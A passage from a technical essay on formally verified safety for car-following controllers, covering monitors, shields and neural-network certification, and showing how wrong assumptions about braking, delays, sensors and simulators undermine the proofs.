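If the network is proved to obey the constraint, the car's shield never has to override it. A monitor around the original large network would have prevented the crash that Teuber and colleagues found, but only by overriding the network on the road. Searching in advance finds such errors in time to retrain the network, including errors that testing is unlikely to reveal. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It ran for 30,000 time steps in testing without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input range. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind rarely produces.

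Any change to the network's weights invalidates the certificate. The envelope's proof remains valid, so recertifying a network of this size takes minutes, but a controller that keeps learning on the road would need recertification after every update. A monitor doesn't have to change when the network does, but it needs a fallback action ready at all times. A fully certified network needs no fallback, and the retrained ACC network needs one, an emergency brake, only in a small part of its range.

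The two approaches also rely on different assumptions. The proof about the network is done outside the theorem prover, so it depends on the correctness of NCubeV and the solvers it calls. It also treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the network in the car computes with rounded ones. VeriPhy's generated code accounts for rounding when it evaluates a monitor.

Neither approach corrects a weakness in the model. Like the relative model behind JSC, the ACC model of Teuber and colleagues assumes that the leader does not brake. A monitor derived from it would therefore permit tailgating at motorway speed, and NCubeV would certify a network that tailgates. If the leader does brake, only a model monitor can detect that the assumption has failed, so a certified network still needs one.

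## What the model assumes, and what happens when it is wrong

A shield and a certified network enforce the same safe-distance test, so both depend on its inputs. Sensors measure the gap and the two speeds. An engineer chooses the other four inputs in advance: the follower's guaranteed braking b, the leader's hardest braking B, the follower's greatest acceleration A and the longest delay ε. The required gap grows when b falls, or when B, A or ε rises. Overestimating b or underestimating B, A or ε therefore makes the test unsafe, while the opposite errors only make the car keep more distance than it needs.

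The constants are bounds, so the real values may vary within them during a trip. The highway model of Prebet and colleagues explicitly lets braking power and reaction time change while the car drives. The safety proof does not cover real values that fall outside the bounds.

In the standard example, both cars travel at 30 m/s. With b = 6 m/s², B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds, the required gap is 22.8 metres. The table shows the gap the same formula requires when conditions differ from these. In every row, a monitor that still uses the original constants allows the follower to accelerate at any gap above 22.8 metres.

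| Real conditions | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 22.8 |
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 60.8 |
| Follower brakes at 4 m/s², leader at 5.3 m/s² | 32.6 |
| Follower brakes at 3.5 m/s² | 77.1 |
| Leader brakes at 10 m/s² | 34.0 |
| Leader stops on the spot | 79.0 |
| Delay of 0.317 s | 31.6 |
| Delay of 1.1 s | 64.4 |
| Delay of 2 s | 104.1 |

### The follower's brakes

The follower's stopping distance, v_f²/(2b), is the largest term in the test, and b also determines how much road the car needs to lose the speed it gained during the delay. On a flat road, tyres can slow a car by at most the friction coefficient times gravity. Braking at 6 m/s² requires a coefficient of about 0.61, and braking at 4 m/s² about 0.41. On ice, where the coefficient is roughly 0.1, the limit is about 1 m/s², and a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 450 metres to stop.

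Suppose that rain cuts the follower's braking from 6 to 4 m/s², while the leader has better tyres and can still brake at 8. The follower is 22.8 metres behind, so the test just passes and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s². At that moment the leader brakes as hard as it can. A tenth of a second later, the follower has covered 3.01 metres, is travelling at 30.2 m/s and starts to brake. From then on, t seconds after the leader began braking, the gap in metres is

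`22.83 − 0.6t − 2t²`

The two cars collide after about 3.2 seconds. The follower is then travelling at 17.7 m/s and the leader at 4.1 m/s, a closing speed of about 13.5 m/s (49 km/h).

Rain usually reduces both cars' braking, but the two losses don't cancel out. If the leader's braking also falls by a third, to 5.3 m/s², the gap closes more slowly, but the cars still touch after 5.4 seconds, at about 7.8 m/s. The difference between the two stopping distances is inversely proportional to the grip, so with two thirds of the grip it is one and a half times as large, 28.1 metres instead of 18.75.

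The model monitor gives almost no warning of this, because ordinary following needs only gentle braking, and a car that can brake at 4 m/s² follows gentle commands as well as one that can brake at 6 m/s². The difference first shows in an emergency. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the follower's speed is 29.8 m/s instead of the predicted 29.6 m/s, and the monitor can raise an alarm. By then the gap is 22.6 metres, and braking can no longer prevent the collision.

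Other conditions change b less abruptly. On a 5% descent, gravity reduces both cars' deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the required gap to about 26 metres. Extra load barely changes the deceleration when tyre grip limits braking, because the added weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road. But if the brakes are the limit, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² with a mass of 1,500 kg manages only 4.7 m/s² at 1,900 kg. Worn tread reduces braking mainly in the wet, so a value of b measured on a dry test track may be too high in rain.

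A larger reduction can come from the ACC system's own software. According to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019), the ISO standard for ACC recommends deceleration limits that fall from 5 m/s² at low speed to 3.5 m/s² at high speed. ISO has a draft revision in its enquiry phase, so these figures may change. In *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for such limits in production cars, including a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius. To push the ACC to its limit, a human driver in the car ahead braked harder than the ACC would. The limits they found also tightened as speed rose. They suspect manufacturers do this for comfort, and warn that it can leave too little space between cars or even cause a crash.

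The correct value of b for a learned controller therefore depends on how its fallback action reaches the brakes. If the command passes through an ACC interface that limits braking to 3.5 m/s², then b is 3.5, even if the brakes can do more, and the required gap is 77.1 metres, or 2.6 seconds. ISO requires ACC systems to offer at least one time gap between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, which at 30 m/s is 45 to 66 metres. A car following at that distance would fail the test with b = 3.5 and have to brake, but if b were set to 6 it would pass and the guarantee would not hold. Manufacturers can accept low braking limits because the driver is supposed to take over when the ACC can't brake hard enough, but the theorem doesn't include a driver who can intervene.

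### Leaders that stop faster than the model allows

B appears only in the leader's stopping distance, v_l²/(2B), and the dangerous error is to set it too low. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) uses a maximum braking of 10 m/s². If the leader in the example can brake that hard and the follower still can't guarantee more than 6 m/s², the required gap is 34.0 metres.

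The 2011 theorem of Loos and colleagues covers a leader only while its deceleration stays within the limits of its brakes. A collision can exceed those limits. A car that hits a parked lorry at 30 m/s and stops within two metres decelerates at an average of 225 m/s². This doesn't matter on the highway they model, because every car runs the same controller and none ever hits anything. On a real road, however, most leaders have human drivers, who can crash. If the leader stops on the spot, a follower 22.8 metres behind hits it at 26 m/s, even though it starts braking after a tenth of a second.

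An engineer could cover this case by treating the leader's stopping distance as zero. The test is then the same as for the stop-line car, with the line at the leader's rear bumper, and it requires a gap of 79 metres at 30 m/s. The proof works for this choice and for B = 8. Engineers and regulators would have to decide whether protection against a rare kind of crash justifies 56 metres more road for every car.

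A leader can also swerve around an obstacle that the follower then hits. Suppose the leader changes lanes 20 metres before a stationary car. Ignoring the length of the cars, the follower is now 42.8 metres from the stationary car and needs 79 metres to stop, so it hits the car at about 21 m/s. The verified highway model treats a departing car as harmless because it assumes that car was at a safe distance from the next one, but here the leader was too close to the stationary car.

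### Brakes that take time to act

Loos and colleagues simplify by assuming that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, whereas real cars respond later and gradually. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) reports that full-scale electric test cars with electronically controlled motors and brakes do not respond to a command for 0.15 seconds. Their acceleration then approaches the commanded value with a lag of 0.067 seconds, covering about 63% of the difference in that time.

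The existing proof can account for both effects. A lag never adds more distance than a complete delay of the same length, so the engineer can add the two figures to the time between decisions. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, ε becomes 0.317 seconds and the required gap becomes 31.6 metres. If the engineer leaves ε at 0.1 seconds, the follower in the example hits the leader after 3.7 seconds at a closing speed of about 10 m/s, even with perfect brakes on a dry road.

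The delay would also cause a model monitor that uses the exact equations to raise an alarm after every change of command, because the car keeps its old acceleration for the first 0.15 seconds.

ACC systems may deliberately build up braking much more slowly. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) takes its ACC braking model from a standard that limits the average rate at which deceleration may rise to 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s and 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s. At 2.5 m/s³, braking takes 2.4 seconds to reach 6 m/s², and a stop from 30 m/s takes 109.6 metres, compared with 75 if full braking were immediate. Emergency braking need not follow this rule, so whether the rule applies to the fallback command depends, as with the limit on deceleration, on whether the command is sent as ACC braking or as emergency braking.

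If the delay is known, a controller can partly compensate by predicting where the car will be when the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) simulates an ACC safety filter with and without this prediction. With the prediction, the follower's speed and safety margin match those of a car without delay, and its acceleration follows the same curve, shifted in time. The prediction doesn't cover the leader's future decisions, so a worst-case proof would still have to allow for the leader braking hard during the delay.

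*Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway* (Ma, Pagilla and Darbha, 2025) points out that the actuation delay can be difficult to determine. It studies a different property, string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes back along a line of cars. It shows that ACC needs a time gap of at least twice the upper bound on the actuation delay to be string stable. If that bound is 0.15 seconds, the minimum gap is 0.3 seconds, or 9 metres at 30 m/s. A gap large enough to keep traffic smooth can therefore be far too small to prevent a collision.

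The maximum acceleration A is the only constant that is easy to set safely. Zhou and colleagues model the acceleration limit of ACC systems as a straight line that falls with speed, reaching 0.55 m/s² at 30 m/s. The example uses a cautious 2 m/s², which adds only 0.7 metres to the required gap when the delay is 0.1 seconds.

### How long a follower takes to respond

Measurements show that ACC systems respond with a delay, although some traffic studies assume they respond instantly because their sensors measure the leader's speed directly. *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) uses data from 16 cars, 11 of them with commercial ACC, on Italian motorways and a Swedish test track. The response time is the time shift at which the follower's acceleration best matches the earlier difference in speed between the two cars. It was around 2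 seconds for the two systems shown in detail, and about 1.1 seconds for another system in an earlier test.

If ε took these values, the test would require gaps of 104.1 and 64.4 metres at 30 m/s. At their shortest settings, the ACC systems on the motorways mostly kept time gaps of 0.9 to 1.5 seconds, or 27 to 45 metres at that speed, so none of them could pass the test.

The figures describe ordinary driving, though, and part of the delay is probably deliberate smoothing. Makridis and colleagues advise using the response time of automatic emergency braking in safety studies instead. A shield that commands the brakes directly can have a much smaller ε than one that only adjusts the speed a production ACC aims for, because the latter's response time includes the ACC's.

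The proof also needs the longest delay, but typical delays are easier to obtain. The two electric test cars exchanged speed and acceleration by radio, and their most common latency was 20 milliseconds, which doesn't show how long the slowest message took. In their 2013 paper, Loos and colleagues argue that no bound is possible for wireless data, because no message is guaranteed to arrive. Their controller waits a set time for a message, then hands control to the driver if none arrives. A short timeout lets the car follow closely but calls on the driver often, and a long one forces the controller to be more cautious. The proof ends at the handover, so it again doesn't cover the driver's reaction time.

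### Curves and hills

The model places both cars on a line, so each position is a single number. Loos and colleagues limit their result to straight stretches of highway and leave curved lanes to future work.

On a curve, the error in measured distance is the smaller problem. Radar measures the straight line to the leader, which is shorter than the road between the cars, so the error is on the cautious side. For a 40-metre gap on a curve with a 300-metre radius, the error is 3 centimetres.

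Braking is more serious, because the tyres share their grip between turning and slowing down. To a good approximation, the squares of the two accelerations add up to the square of the total available. On that same curve, a car at 30 m/s needs 3 m/s² of acceleration towards the inside. If its tyres can provide 6 m/s² in total, √(36 − 9) = 5.2 m/s² is left for braking, so a b of 6 m/s² is too high.

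At the bottom of a dip, the follower may still be going downhill when the leader is already climbing, so gravity weakens the follower's braking and strengthens the leader's. On 5% slopes this could add up to 10 metres to the required gap, although the follower soon reaches the climb too. The model also rules out negative speeds, so it doesn't cover a leader that rolls back while starting on a hill. A roll of half a metre can be enough to hit a follower that was standing safely behind it.

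### Which car is the leader?

Loos and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that a car can identify its leader if cars broadcast their positions and lanes, but they concede that identifying the leader may be tricky for a car with only its own sensors. A production ACC has to choose a target automatically when several vehicles are ahead, and the ISO standard includes tests for telling targets apart and for following one through a curve.

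If the system mistakes another car for the leader, the monitor calculates correctly but for the wrong car. If that car is nearer and in the next lane, the follower brakes unnecessarily. If it is further ahead, the test may pass with a gap of 80 metres when the real leader is 20 metres away.

The 2018 standard does not generally require ACC to respond to stationary or slow-moving vehicles. It counts a vehicle as slow if its speed is below 1 m/s or 10% of the follower's speed, whichever is greater. For a follower travelling at 30 m/s, the threshold is 3 m/s. A system may therefore meet the standard and still drive at full speed towards the end of a traffic jam, unless it was already following one of the cars there. The same exemption covers a stationary car revealed when the leader swerves. The standard also allows a minimum distance below which the system need not measure distance or relative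 speed. The two-car model treats a stationary car as a leader with v_l = 0, but a monitor that relies on a system that ignores such cars has no leader to check against.

### Cars that cut in

The verified highway model assumes that a car changing lanes first checks that the invariant will hold behind it, which human drivers don't do. If a car moves in 10 metres ahead of the follower when both are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is shorter than the 18.75 metres the invariant requires. From that moment the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, even though the controller made no error.

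The danger depends mostly on what the newcomer does next. If it keeps its speed and the follower brakes at 6 m/s², the follower's stopping point stays fixed while the newcomer's moves forward at 30 m/s, and the invariant holds again after 0.3 seconds. If the follower brakes at only 2 m/s², this takes 0.8 seconds. But if the newcomer brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it enters the lane, and the follower takes 0.1 seconds to react, they collide after 2.8 seconds at about 6.4 m/s.

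Cut-ins are common enough to have disturbed the openACC road tests. Makridis and colleagues tried several time-gap settings, but other drivers kept moving into the gaps, so the team set every car to the shortest setting. Using a more cautious test to allow for uncertain constants therefore makes the assumption about cut-ins more likely to fail. A follower that leaves 60 metres because its b might be 4 will have more cars cut in than one that leaves 25.

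### Room for measurement errors

The 2011 proof treats the gap and the speeds as exactly known, but the monitor gets measured values. Loos and colleagues leave sensor inaccuracy to future work. If each error has a known limit, the engineer can calculate the extra gap needed by assuming that the true gap is smaller than measured, the follower is faster and the leader is slower, each by the full limit.

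Let d̂, v̂_f and v̂_l be the measured gap and speeds, and let e_d, e_f and e_l be the largest possible errors. R stands for the gap that the original test requires at the measured speeds. Putting the worst values into the test and multiplying out the squares gives

`d̂ > R + e_d + (2v̂_f·e_f + e_f²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·ε·e_f + (2v̂_l·e_l − e_l²)/(2B)`

(If the leader's measured speed is below e_l, its worst-case speed is zero and the last term becomes v̂_l²/(2B).)

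Suppose the measurements can be wrong by up to half a metre for the gap, 0.2 m/s for the follower's speed and 0.5 m/s for the leader's. At 30 m/s, allowing for these errors adds 0.5, 1.0 and 1.9 metres respectively, which raises the required gap from 22.8 to 26.2 metres. The margin for the gap error is the same at any speed, but the margins for the speed errors grow roughly in proportion to speed, so accurate speeds matter more than accurate distances on a motorway. At 30 m/s, an error of 1 m/s in the follower's speed adds about five metres to the required gap, and the same error in the leader's speed adds nearly four.

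This stricter test needs no new safety proof, because whenever the measured values pass it, the true values pass the original test and the original theorem applies. The option to remain stopped needs more care, because a car with a measured speed of zero may be creeping at 0.2 m/s. Keeping the brakes on avoids this problem.

The formula can be too cautious if the errors in the two cars' speeds are linked. A radar measures the difference between the two speeds, and the system adds the follower's own speed to get the leader's. If the follower's speedometer reads 1 m/s too low, the estimate for the leader is also 1 m/s too low. The two errors then largely cancel, so the necessary margin is about 1.4 metres instead of almost nine.

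All of this depends on the assumed limits never being exceeded. The satellite receivers in the openACC road tests reported an average horizontal accuracy better than 50 centimetres, and the more precise equipment on the test track was accurate to 2 centimetres. If two cars computed their gap from broadcast positions, each off by 50 centimetres, the gap could be off by a metre. Individual errors can be larger than the average, however, and in one tunnel the receivers gave low-quality positions, so an e_d taken from open-road data would have been wrong there.

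### Monitors that don't know the true state

Measurement errors also complicate the model monitor, because it compares two readings that are both inexact. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend their ModelPlex method to handle inexact readings.

Their solution requires the controller to choose an action that is safe for every true state compatible with the reading, as in the stricter test above. The monitor checks only whether the model can connect some true states, one near each reading. If no such states exist, the model or the sensor is wrong. If they do exist and the controller has kept its margin, the invariant still holds for the true state.

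The monitor can also account for imperfect actuators. When wheels slip, the car's real acceleration differs from the commanded one, and the difference can be calculated only afterwards, from the change in speed. The monitor therefore checks whether any acceleration within a stated margin of the command is consistent with the observed motion. The model must allow for that margin from the start, and the safety proof must cover it.

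A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss slow changes. Suppose the leader's measured speed may be off by 0.5 m/s, and the model assumes the leader loses at most 0.8 m/s per 0.1-second cycle. Two successive readings may then differ by up to 1.8 m/s without an alarm. A leader that brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 loses 0.9 m/s per cycle, so the monitor may never raise an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that over n steps the true value can drift by up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction, where Δ is the largest sensor error.

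A monitor that uses past readings reduces this problem. It doesn't store them all, but keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true value. At each step it moves the bounds as the model predicts, then narrows them with the new reading. If the true value keeps drifting from the model's predictions, eventually no value fits both the bounds and the new reading, and the monitor raises an alarm. For the leader that brakes at 9 m/s², this happens once the effect of braking beyond the model's assumed limit exceeds the sensor error. That takes just over one second if the readings happen to be exact, and just over two if the errors are as misleading as possible. A leader braking that hard from 30 m/s stops in 3.3 seconds, so the alarm may still come too late to help.

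Allowing for sensor error makes the monitor's formulas longer. For a model of road traffic control, the monitor grew from 197 operators to 877, which is still little work for a car's computer.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove when a fallback can keep the system safe. The fallback can always correct a bad decision, because it replaces the decision before it takes effect. The monitor detects motion outside the model only after it has happened, so for that case they prove only that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the violation began.

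### A leader that the sensor misses

These methods all assume what Mitsch and Platzer call non-faulty sensors, meaning that every reading lies within Δ of the true value. A camera that fails to detect the car ahead breaks this assumption. The system then reports no leader, and the monitor has to treat the gap as unlimited when it may be 20 metres. No finite Δ covers such an error. If the engineer allowed for it by assuming that an undetected car might always be just ahead, the test would never pass and the follower could never start moving.

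A leader that disappears for a moment is easier to handle, because the controller can assume that it has been braking at B since the last reading, which amounts to a longer ε. In the example, going without readings for up to half a second raises the required gap from 22.8 to 39.1 metres. This works only if the system has already detected the car and the interruption is of limited length.

Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, the software that combines readings from several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers. Their theorem starts from the output of that software, so it does not cover a leader that both camera and radar miss. Fulton and colleagues describe what verifying the perception itself would involve. The most important requirements concern sequences of images. For instance, an object should not vanish from one image to the next, and its movement should be physically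 plausible. As of that paper, no method could handle both behaviour over time and networks with thousands of inputs. Tools for verifying physical systems handled only the first, and tools for image networks only the second.

### A correct proof with wrong inputs

Errors that look harmless individually add up quickly. Suppose the follower can brake at only 5.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 6, the leader can brake at 9 instead of 8, and the delay is 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1. The sensors also overstate the gap by 0.5 metres and the leader's speed by 0.5 m/s. At a measured gap of 22.8 metres, with both cars measured at 30 m/s, the monitor lets the follower accelerate. The true gap is 22.3 metres, but the formula requires 45.9 metres for the true values.

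The proof would not reveal this, because the theorem contains no specific parameter values. It holds for all values with B ≥ b > 0, even physically unrealistic ones. An engineer could enter a braking deceleration of 60 m/s² for both cars, about six times gravitational acceleration, and a delay of one millisecond. The test would then let the follower accelerate 3.1 centimetres behind a car at motorway speed. KeYmaera's proof covers this case, and ModelPlex would derive a correct monitor for it. A network that tailgates at four centimetres could in principle obtain a valid certificate, because cars with such brakes and delays would not collide.

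## A case study in which the simulator did not match the proof

In their 2025 study, Prebet and colleagues connected a verified car-following model to a public driving simulator. They built the model from the simulator's written specification, then found that the simulator didn't follow the specification. Departures from the model should be easier to check for in a simulator, whose code anyone can read, than on a real road, where nobody can list them all.

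### The task

The 2025 ABZ conference on rigorous software design methods set its participants the shared challenge of developing a safety controller for a self-driving car on a highway. Participants received the specification, the highway-env simulator and several trained agents. The controlled car observes the traffic at regular intervals, chooses an action such as "faster", "slower" or "idle", and keeps to it until the next observation. Other cars may change their acceleration between observations. The safety requirement is that the controlled car never collides. The task has a single-lane version and a multi-lane version.

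### A model with changing brakes and reaction times

For the single lane, Prebet and colleagues wrote this program, given here in simplified form:

`( leader; (follower ∪ ?(t < t_f + ε)); correction; motion )*`

Here t_f is the time of the follower's last decision. On each pass, the leader picks any acceleration within its limits. The follower either makes a new decision or, if less than ε has passed since its last one, keeps to that one. The leader can therefore start braking in the middle of the follower's cycle, whereas in the 2011 program of Loos and colleagues, the follower makes a new decision whenever the leader does. The correction step keeps both speeds between zero and a top speed V.

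The follower's reaction time can vary from one decision to the next, up to ε, and its emergency braking may produce any deceleration between b and B.

The follower may carry out a proposed acceleration a if its stopping point, plus a minimum distance L that allows for the length of the cars, lies short of the leader's stopping point, x_l + v_l²/(2B). The calculation of the follower's stopping point depends on a:

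| Proposed action | Follower's stopping point |
|---|---|
| Brake at b or harder | x_f + v_f²/(2b) |
| Brake more gently, but stop within ε | x_f + v_f²/(−2a) |
| Anything else | x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aε²/2 + εv_f) |

The last row has the same form as the 2011 test but uses the proposed acceleration instead of the maximum A, so it can allow some accelerations while rejecting others. In the earlier example with a 40-metre gap, the new test lets the follower hold its speed if L is small, which the 2011 test forbids. The middle row covers a car that stops before the cycle ends, the case where the formula in Hunt and colleagues' introductory example is wrong.

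If the proposed action fails the test, the follower brakes at b or harder. KeYmaera X proved that this controller never collides with the leader, provided the follower starts with enough room to stop.

A second proof covers a car that approaches the controlled car from behind and may accelerate up to a top speed V without regard for it. The controlled car's fallback is then to speed up. For example, suppose the car behind is travelling at its top speed of 40 m/s, and the controlled car is travelling at 30 m/s and can accelerate at 2 m/s². The gap shrinks by 25 metres before their speeds match, so it must be larger than that to begin with. A car with a slow car ahead and a fast car behind might need to brake and accelerate at once. This conflict doesn't arise in the model because it contains only two cars, and the experiments with networks deal only with following.

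### From three outputs to an acceleration

The proved controller chooses an acceleration, but the single-lane network computes three numbers, one each for brake, idle and accelerate. Software around the network carries out the action with the largest number, and in a tie it chooses the slower action.

To account for this difference, Prebet and colleagues wrote a second controller as a hybrid program. It lets the three numbers take any values, converts the largest into an acceleration, and discards every run in which that acceleration fails the safety test. They then proved that the second program refines the first, meaning the first can do everything the second does, so the existing safety proof covers both.

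ModelPlex, the method for deriving monitors, turned this second program into a formula. The formula mentioned quantities that the network never receives, such as the clock and the current accelerations. Prebet and colleagues removed them and proved that the shorter version is equivalent, as long as the surrounding software translates the network's outputs correctly. In the shorter version, braking always passes. Idling passes if

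`v_f²/(2b) + εv_f + L < gap + v_l²/(2B)`

where the gap is x_l − x_f. Accelerating has to pass the corresponding test for A.

VeriPhy, Justified Speculative Control (JSC) and NCubeV use this formula in different ways. When the formula rejects an action, VeriPhy brakes instead. JSC removes rejected actions, then selects the network's preferred action from the rest. NCubeV searches in advance for states inside the invariant where the network would choose a rejected action.

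### Where the simulator departed from the specification

The agents supplied with the task did not meet the condition on translating outputs. In the specification, "slower" makes the car brake, but in the simulator as configured for these agents, it lowers a target speed by one 5 m/s step on a scale from 0 to 40 m/s, and a simple controller then moves the car's speed towards the target. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "slower" changes the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerates. Similarly, "faster" can make the car brake. The proof does not cover such a car, because the proof's fallback requires an action that reliably produces a deceleration of at least b.

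Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to a setting in which each action sets the acceleration directly, and trained new networks. This setting is also easy to get wrong. It takes a minimum and a maximum, and if a user enters three accelerations instead, the simulator spreads its actions between the first two. Entering −5, 0 and 5 m/s² would give actions between −5 and 0 m/s², none of which would make the car speed up.

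The simulated traffic also braked too gently. The specification allows a leader to brake at B, but highway-env controls the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula developed to study traffic congestion. Under this model, leaders almost never brake hard, so a learner rarely encounters the hard braking that the safe distance is meant to handle. Recorded traffic has the same drawback. *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* finds that existing agents trained on real driving data fail in safety-critical situations, and proposes training agents on randomly generated, more demanding situations.

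When the follower braked, the simulator always gave it the full deceleration B, although the specification guarantees only b. With the values from earlier examples, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², an agent would learn that it can stop from 30 m/s in 56 metres, but at the guaranteed deceleration it would need 75. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator starts its runs from a small part of the permitted states. The simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above V, which the model excludes.

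The last mismatch is that the model's cars move continuously, while highway-env advances them in steps by the Euler method. In its simplest form, this method treats the speed as constant during each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far in each one. Over a complete stop from speed v with steps of length h, the error adds up to vh/2. At ten steps per second, a car stopping from 30 m/s ends up 1.5 metres too far along, and a leader stopping from 10 m/s half a metre. The final gap between them is therefore a metre too small, and a follower that starts with less than a metre to spare can hit the leader in the simulator even though it would stop in time under the model's equations. At a hundred steps per second, the gap is only 10 centimetres too small.

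### What the two networks did

Prebet and colleagues trained the first network, which has two layers of 256 nodes, in the default traffic. They made training harder for the second. At least 80% of the runs were to start inside the invariant, and a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control cycle, so about 80% of cars would begin one within ten cycles. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 nodes, which makes it easier to verify, and set both b and B to 5 m/s², which removes the variation in braking that the model allows for.

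| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the verified condition | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| NCubeV's running time (hours) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking leader | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, default traffic | 0 | – |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, braking leader | 996 | 0 |

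The first network looked flawless in the default traffic. When the leader made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 99.6% of runs, although every run started in a state from which it could have stopped in time. The test also limited the follower to its minimum braking b, so the figure doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

With either run-time check, the first network had no crashes in 1,000 runs in either kind of traffic:

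| Traffic | Reward, network alone | Reward with VeriPhy's approach | Reward with JSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Braking leader | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

In the default traffic, VeriPhy's approach of replacing rejected actions with braking reduced the reward by about 5%, while JSC did not reduce it. One difference is that JSC can idle when accelerating is forbidden. It idled in 6.3% of time steps, and VeriPhy's approach never did.

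### No crash in 1,000 runs, and 11,059 counterexample regions

The second network passed its driving test but failed verification, which is possible because the two covered different sets of states. The test drew its starting states from the simulator, and Prebet and colleagues had reduced the number of cars on the road so that enough of these states would satisfy the invariant. NCubeV checked every state in the specified range, including those the simulator seldom or never produces. If 1,000 independent runs finish without a crash, there is 95% confidence that the crash rate for runs drawn in the same way is below about 0.3%, but this gives no information about other starting states.

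The effect is clearest for the first network, because it drove in the same default traffic in both cases. It had no crashes from 1,000 starting states that the simulator supplied, but Prebet and colleagues found 538 crashes from states that NCubeV supplied. Immediate braking would have prevented all 538.

As with the earlier ACC network, a forbidden action does not necessarily end in a crash. The number of regions does not measure how often the network errs, because a region can be tiny. The second network's higher crash counts do not prove that it drives worse than the first, because its condition covered up to five cars and the other settings had also changed. Prebet and colleagues assumed that each additional car was faster than the car behind it, so a leader had no slower car ahead to run into.

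For the second network, they also checked whether immediate emergency braking would have prevented the crashes. The follower still crashed in 181 of the default-traffic cases and 40 of those with a braking leader. The Euler method caused these crashes, which the theorem rules out because all these states lie inside the invariant. With finer time steps, the crashes under emergency braking disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

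### What the shield still guarantees

JSC normally stops restricting the learner when the observed motion contradicts the model. In Prebet and colleagues' early experiments, the simulator and the model differed so much that this rule would have switched the shield off over most of the state space. They therefore dropped the check on motion and tested only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They had to adjust that check too, because the simulator produced impermissible speeds that would also have switched the shield off.

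Widening the speed limits probably does little harm to a follower, because V does not appear in the test for following. Dropping the check on motion weakens the guarantee much more, because the safety theorem for JSC assumes that the cars move as the model allows. The experimenters already had evidence against this assumption and chose to ignore it so that the shield would keep working.

This was a sensible choice for the experiment, because many of the mismatches are harmless. A follower has more room than the proof requires if it brakes harder than b or if its leader never brakes at B. But the Euler errors leave it with less room. The 181 and 40 crashes under emergency braking show that in this simulator a follower can satisfy the invariant, take the proof's prescribed action and still hit the leader.

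Prebet and colleagues write that the run-time checks "provably" avoid the first network's crashes. This is true of the model, but for the simulator the claim rests on 1,000 runs without a crash in each kind of traffic. Those runs are good evidence, though statistical, like the second network's clean test.

The relaxed check also fails late, when no action proven safe is left. If JSC then lifts its restriction, as in the original design, the network can accelerate even though the car is already too close to the one ahead. A shield that keeps replacing rejected actions would at least brake.

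### Should the model or the simulator change?

Whenever the model and the simulator disagreed, Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct. They doubt that this is always right, and ask whether they should have written a different model instead of changing the actions available to the network. They defend their choice on the grounds that the specification describes braking as the model does, but note that other projects may have no specification.

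A different model could have covered the target-speed actions, but it would have been less convenient because it would have had to include the target speed and the controller that tracks it. Since one "slower" command may not slow the car at all, the fallback would have to be a series of commands, and the follower would need a longer gap to allow time for them. Unlike the existing proof, the resulting proof would have applied to the agents that ABZ supplied.

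Whether to change the model or the simulator also depends on what the simulator is for. If a real car's speed control works by target speeds, the simulator is right and the model has to change. No real car moves in Euler steps, so that mismatch calls for a finer simulation. The gentle leaders are consistent with the model, which allows leaders to drive gently. They are a fault in the training, and a proof that covers every permitted leader can't make up for a learner trained only on gentle ones. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

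### Other teams on the same highway

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, kept the supplied agents and added a simpler check on their actions. When the gap is no larger than the RSS distance, their rule replaces the agent's action with "slower". The agents crashed 210 times in 400 runs without any rule, and once in 800 runs with one. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from agents rewarded for causing collisions. On the single lane, the ordinary agent had no crashes in 100 runs even without the rule.

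The problem with target speeds also affects this shield, because "slower" may not produce the braking that the RSS formula assumes. The rule probably succeeded on the single lane partly because the simulated leaders rarely brake. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations, to confirm that their rule outputs "slower" whenever the gap is too small, but they did not prove that "slower" prevents a collision.

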